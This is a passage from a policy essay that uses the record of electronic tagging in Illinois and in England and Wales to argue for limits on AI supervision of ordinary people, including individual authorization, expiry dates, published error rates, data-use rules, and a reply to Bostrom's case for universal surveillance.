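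Segal and colleagues did not evaluate the higher threshold for ordering a tag. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), which supports the Act, reports on hearings that volunteers watched in a Chicago courthouse in spring 2025. Judges jailed or tagged 80.4 percent of defendants whose low risk scores pointed to release with few conditions. The hearings were about whether to jail someone, so they probably involved more serious accusations than most cases. Still, the finding suggests that judges can satisfy a strict test without changing many of their decisions.

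The rule on sentence credit is still developing. On November 19, 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that defendants can earn credit for time on electronic monitoring even if they are allowed to leave home for up to 12 hours a day (Hecke, 2026, *Electronic monitoring counts toward prison sentence*).

Evaluators have also compared court attendance before and after cash bail ended in September 2023, but the monitoring rules had applied since July 2021, so the comparison provides little evidence about them. In 22 counties, the rate of warrants for missed court dates fell from 13.5 to 11.5 percent, according to Prison Legal News, though it rose from 13.1 to 16.1 percent for one group of more serious charges.

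The escape rule worked because it changed what a prosecutor had to prove, whereas the review rule only called for judges to reconsider orders that they could safely leave in place.

### Permission that runs out

Individual authorization would rule out most AI supervision of ordinary people. After a specific threat, a school could monitor one pupil's messages for six weeks, but it could not scan 10,000 accounts in case somebody made a threat. The reason has to concern the person, because a signature alone restrains nobody. At 30 seconds per review, about 1,600 full-time officials could approve the monitoring of 50 million adults six times a year:

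50,000,000 × 6 × 30 seconds = 2.5 million hours, or about 1,600 people working 1,600 hours each.

The stated purpose also has to be narrow enough to exclude something. "Student safety" could cover nearly anything a pupil writes, while "threats of violence against other pupils" would exclude swearing, homework and a photography project.

Monitoring should end automatically unless an official gives new reasons to continue. In Illinois, people stay on a tag until a judge acts to remove it. Segal and colleagues recommend maximum lengths and, for people who keep the rules, automatic steps down from a tag to a curfew and then to no restrictions. AI supervision could apply an end date more reliably than a court does, because software can switch off the sensors without anyone having to remember. Rewards for staying monitored, such as an insurance discount, could still discourage people from leaving,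 as sentence credit does in Illinois.

### A response that works before the system grows

Until January 2026, Cook County's court treated an absence as a major violation only after 48 hours. The chief judge tightened the rules after several high-profile cases, including the attack on a Chicago train described earlier, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Cook Co. judge toughens electronic monitoring protocols after CTA fiery attack* (2026). The new rules cut the threshold to three hours and required major violations to come before a judge within 24 hours (Circuit Court of Cook County's *Circuit Court Strengthens Electronic Monitoring Oversight and Response Protocols*).

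Even a quick report may not be enough. In October 2026, Cook County's chief prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, called the killing of a Chicago transit worker the latest proof that monitoring was broken, according to CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof* (2026). The accused man was on a monitor as part of his probation for shoplifting. The Coalition to End Money Bond replied in *State's Attorney Burke Obscures the Facts to Attack Pretrial Release* (2026) that probation staff had told the court about every violation and that the court had issued a warrant when he missed a hearing. If so, the monitor worked and the staff and court responded, but nobody arrested him before the killing.

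An operator should therefore test the whole sequence, from the alert to the person who acts on it, before adding each new group. It could send 200 realistic test alerts at random times, including nights and weekends. If all 200 got the right response, the true failure rate would probably be below 1.5 percent (3 ÷ 200, a standard approximation for 95 percent confidence).

England and Wales could not have passed such a test, because nobody had agreed on the standard for passing. The National Audit Office found no shared definition of a "more responsive" system, including how quickly police or probation staff should act. The planned expansion is still expected to add about 4,200 bail breaches a year that require a police response and end in custody.

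### Error rates that mean something

In 2021, University of Chicago researchers found that over 80 percent of the alerts in the Cook County sheriff's program were false positives, according to Segal and colleagues. Operators of AI supervision should have to publish the share of their alerts that are false and what happened after the correct ones.

The share of monitored people reported as absent depends on how absence is defined. The Circuit Court of Cook County released new data in May 2026, after prosecutors accused a man who had escaped monitoring of killing a police officer. The data showed that 244 of 3,048 monitored people, or 8 percent, were absent without leave (ABC7 Chicago's *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL*). That count included people whose batteries had run out or whose devices had lost contact. The percentage had also risen since January, when the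 threshold for counting someone as absent fell from 48 hours to three. The Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) attributed the rise to better detection, because its supplier's data showed no increase in the total number of alarms.

An AI operator should publish the number of raw alerts next to the number staff confirmed, and mark the date of every change in the software or the rules. It should also have people check a random sample of what the software did not flag, because otherwise nobody can estimate how much the software misses. The law should require publication. Illinois courts are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and Cook County's prosecutors stopped updating their public data on charges in November 2024.

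### An explanation before a penalty

Zhao (2025) warns in *The Defense Attorney's Arsenal In Challenging Electronic Monitoring* that low batteries and lost GPS signals can still lead to arrest. Cook County's current procedure reduces this risk. Probation staff first check whether an alert reflects a major violation, a faulty device or an emergency. If they find a major violation, they report it by the next business day, and a judge decides what to do.

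When an AI supervisor raises an alert, it could immediately show the person the record and the rule, and ask what happened. Someone who did not build the case should then decide on any penalty. Emergencies need an exception. If a pupil writes that she plans to kill herself tonight, someone should check on her at once, but the school should still hear her explanation before it suspends her or reports her to the police.

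In Illinois, leaving an area is no longer enough for an escape charge, because the prosecutor also has to show what the person intended. This suggests a further protection, that an employer should not treat a gap in the data as misconduct without other evidence that the employee did something wrong.

### Who may use the data?

European governments agreed to most of these principles in 2014, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)4 on electronic monitoring. It calls for courts to make every decision to monitor someone or be able to review it, for regular reviews, and for special care before trial not to monitor people who would otherwise face lighter restrictions. It also says that laws should specifically regulate how agencies share the data, and that public authorities should remain responsible when companies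 do the work.

The recommendation isn't binding, and it covers only criminal justice. Britain's Sentencing Act 2026 lets courts tag some defendants who have no real prospect of being sent straight to prison. That provision is hard to reconcile with the advice on net widening.

Data protection law is binding, but regulators may enforce it too late. Britain's Information Commissioner began asking about the Home Office's pilot of GPS tagging for asylum seekers in August 2022, after a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International, but did not rule until March 2024, more than two months after the pilot had ended. He found that the Home Office had not assessed how intrusive the tracking was, properly considered milder options, or clearly told people how it would use their data. He ordered it to correct its policies on the data it still held, and warned that any similar tracking in future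 would break the law. For AI supervision, an independent body should approve the assessment of intrusiveness before anyone switches on the sensors.

A public body that buys AI supervision should own the records and be able to move them to another supplier. It should also keep a fixed set of past cases and run each new version of the software on them, so it can tell whether a rise in alerts came from people's behavior or from the update. Private employers and insurers would have the same problem, so a regulator should have the right to run this test on their systems. No supplier should be able to sell the data or train other products on it without separate permission.

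### What does the law already forbid?

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of AI supervision. It prohibits manipulative AI that causes significant harm, social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public except in listed cases, such as a search for a missing person.

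A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, left these bans in force and added one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new ban started to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI, which includes many systems for monitoring workers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

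The bans leave large gaps. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether a worker looks angry, but the European Commission's guidelines say the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. AI that reads every email and reports rude ones to a manager could therefore be legal under the Act, though data protection and employment law might still prohibit it.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the main limit on government tracking in the United States. Torrey Grady had finished his sentences for sex offenses when North Carolina ordered him to wear a GPS tag for life. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that fitting the tag was a search and sent the case back. In 2019, North Carolina's highest court found the search unreasonable for people like Grady, who were no longer under supervision and wore tags only because they were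 repeat offenders. It ruled this way partly because the state had offered no evidence that tagging prevented sex crimes. In 2021, the same court accepted lifetime tagging for people convicted of the most serious offenses.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to people who wear no tag, holding that police conduct a search when they obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court extended it again, from days of data to hours (UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026)).

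The Chatrie case began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police used a "geofence warrant", which required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters of the building for half an hour before and after the crime. Google's Location History service recorded its users' positions every two minutes or so, to within about 20 meters. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching the service on. The Court rejected this argument, pointing out that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn on Location History without telling them in the prompt how precise it was or that the government might get the data.

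The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Two justices thought its later stages were not specific enough (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2026). In another case, a federal appeals court in New Orleans had ruled that the Constitution forbids all geofence warrants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

These rulings would make it harder for an American government to search an AI supervisor's records, but they don't stop a private employer or insurer from creating them. *Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded, so it did not settle whether an agency may buy similar data.

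Google may have protected its users more effectively by changing where it kept their location data. It received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI supervisor that only gives advice could likewise process everything on the phone and send nothing to anyone else.

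### Can a supplier set the limits?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, a competitor, made its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the dispute became public.

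Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing in October.

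The dispute suggests that a supplier can refuse to support surveillance, but a government may punish it and buy from someone else. The government's concern has some basis in the tagging record, which shows the danger of depending on a supplier the customer can't control. A company that can block mass surveillance through its software might also be able to change what counts as a violation. Limits on surveillance would be more secure in legislation, which binds every supplier, whoever runs it.

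### Would a catastrophic threat justify watching everyone?

The most serious argument against these rules comes from Bostrom. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use such a weapon even if they suffered greatly for it. Individual authorization would then fail, because nobody would know whom to monitor. Ending the surveillance on a set date could be disastrous. In some scenarios, surveillance would also have to be in place before the invention, so a government that waited for evidence of the danger would act too late.

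The tagging record can't tell us whether such an invention is possible, but it does bear on whether the surveillance would work. Deterrence would be of little use against people willing to die, so the system would have to stop them physically. If it stops each attacker with probability s, and the attackers act independently, its chance of stopping all n of them is

sⁿ.

Suppose one adult in a million attempts an attack, or 50 people among 50 million adults. A system that stopped 99 percent of attackers would have only a 61 percent chance of stopping all 50 (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). To have a 99 percent chance, it could miss no more than about one attacker in 5,000. By comparison, the prison and probation service in England and Wales considers it tolerable for 15 percent of the people who should be tagged to go unmonitored. A system that missed 15 percent of attackers would have about one chance in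 3,400 of stopping all 50.

A defender could fairly reply that tagging is a cheap service for managing mostly minor risks, and that a government facing mass destruction would spend far more and respond much faster. The record shows that institutions have fallen far short of a reliable system even with people whom a court has ordered them to monitor, but it doesn't show that such a system is impossible. Stopping only some attacks would also be very valuable if each one destroyed a city rather than a civilization.

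Bostrom himself describes narrower measures that would give partial protection. To reduce the risk from biological weapons, for example, governments could check and monitor the staff of certain laboratories. They could also let only a few closely watched companies make synthetic DNA, instead of letting anybody buy the machines. These measures would fit the eight rules because they would monitor a few people for a stated reason connected to their work. They wouldn't stop a weapon made from household materials. If such a weapon seemed imminent, the case for setting aside individual authorization would be strong, but the mere possibility of one is a better reason to develop targeted controls than to watch everyone.

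### Do safeguards just make monitoring look acceptable?

Abolitionists, who want to end electronic monitoring, object that rules make it look fair and so encourage courts to use it. A judge may feel better about ordering house arrest if the defendant is allowed out for groceries, and after a 30-second review the court can record that it has considered his rights. Segal and colleagues, who share many of the abolitionists' concerns, call tagging "a form of incarceration itself". Sanders warned in October 2023 that Illinois was expanding pretrial monitoring to 70 of its 102 counties just as its celebrated reform took full effect.

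The recovery in Cook County's numbers fits this view, but Illinois's abolition of cash bail could also explain it. Judges lost one way of controlling defendants, and they might have used more tags with or without the safeguards. The safeguards also helped people, as prosecutors filed about 400 fewer felony escape charges in 2023 than in 2020. If the state abolished tags, some wearers would go free, but others would go to jail, which most of them would find worse.

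Supporters of stricter monitoring don't seem to see the safeguards as a useful way to deflect criticism of monitoring. In September 2026 the Chicago Tribune's editorial board backed the chief prosecutor's call to repeal the safeguards, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *Chicago Tribune Calls to Repeal Human Rights Protections* (2026).

The abolitionist argument is stronger against AI supervision of ordinary people, because they would remain free without it, rather than go to jail. Legislators should therefore decide whether a proposed use is justified before they discuss how often to review it. The evidence on tagging gives them little reason to approve compulsory monitoring of a whole population.
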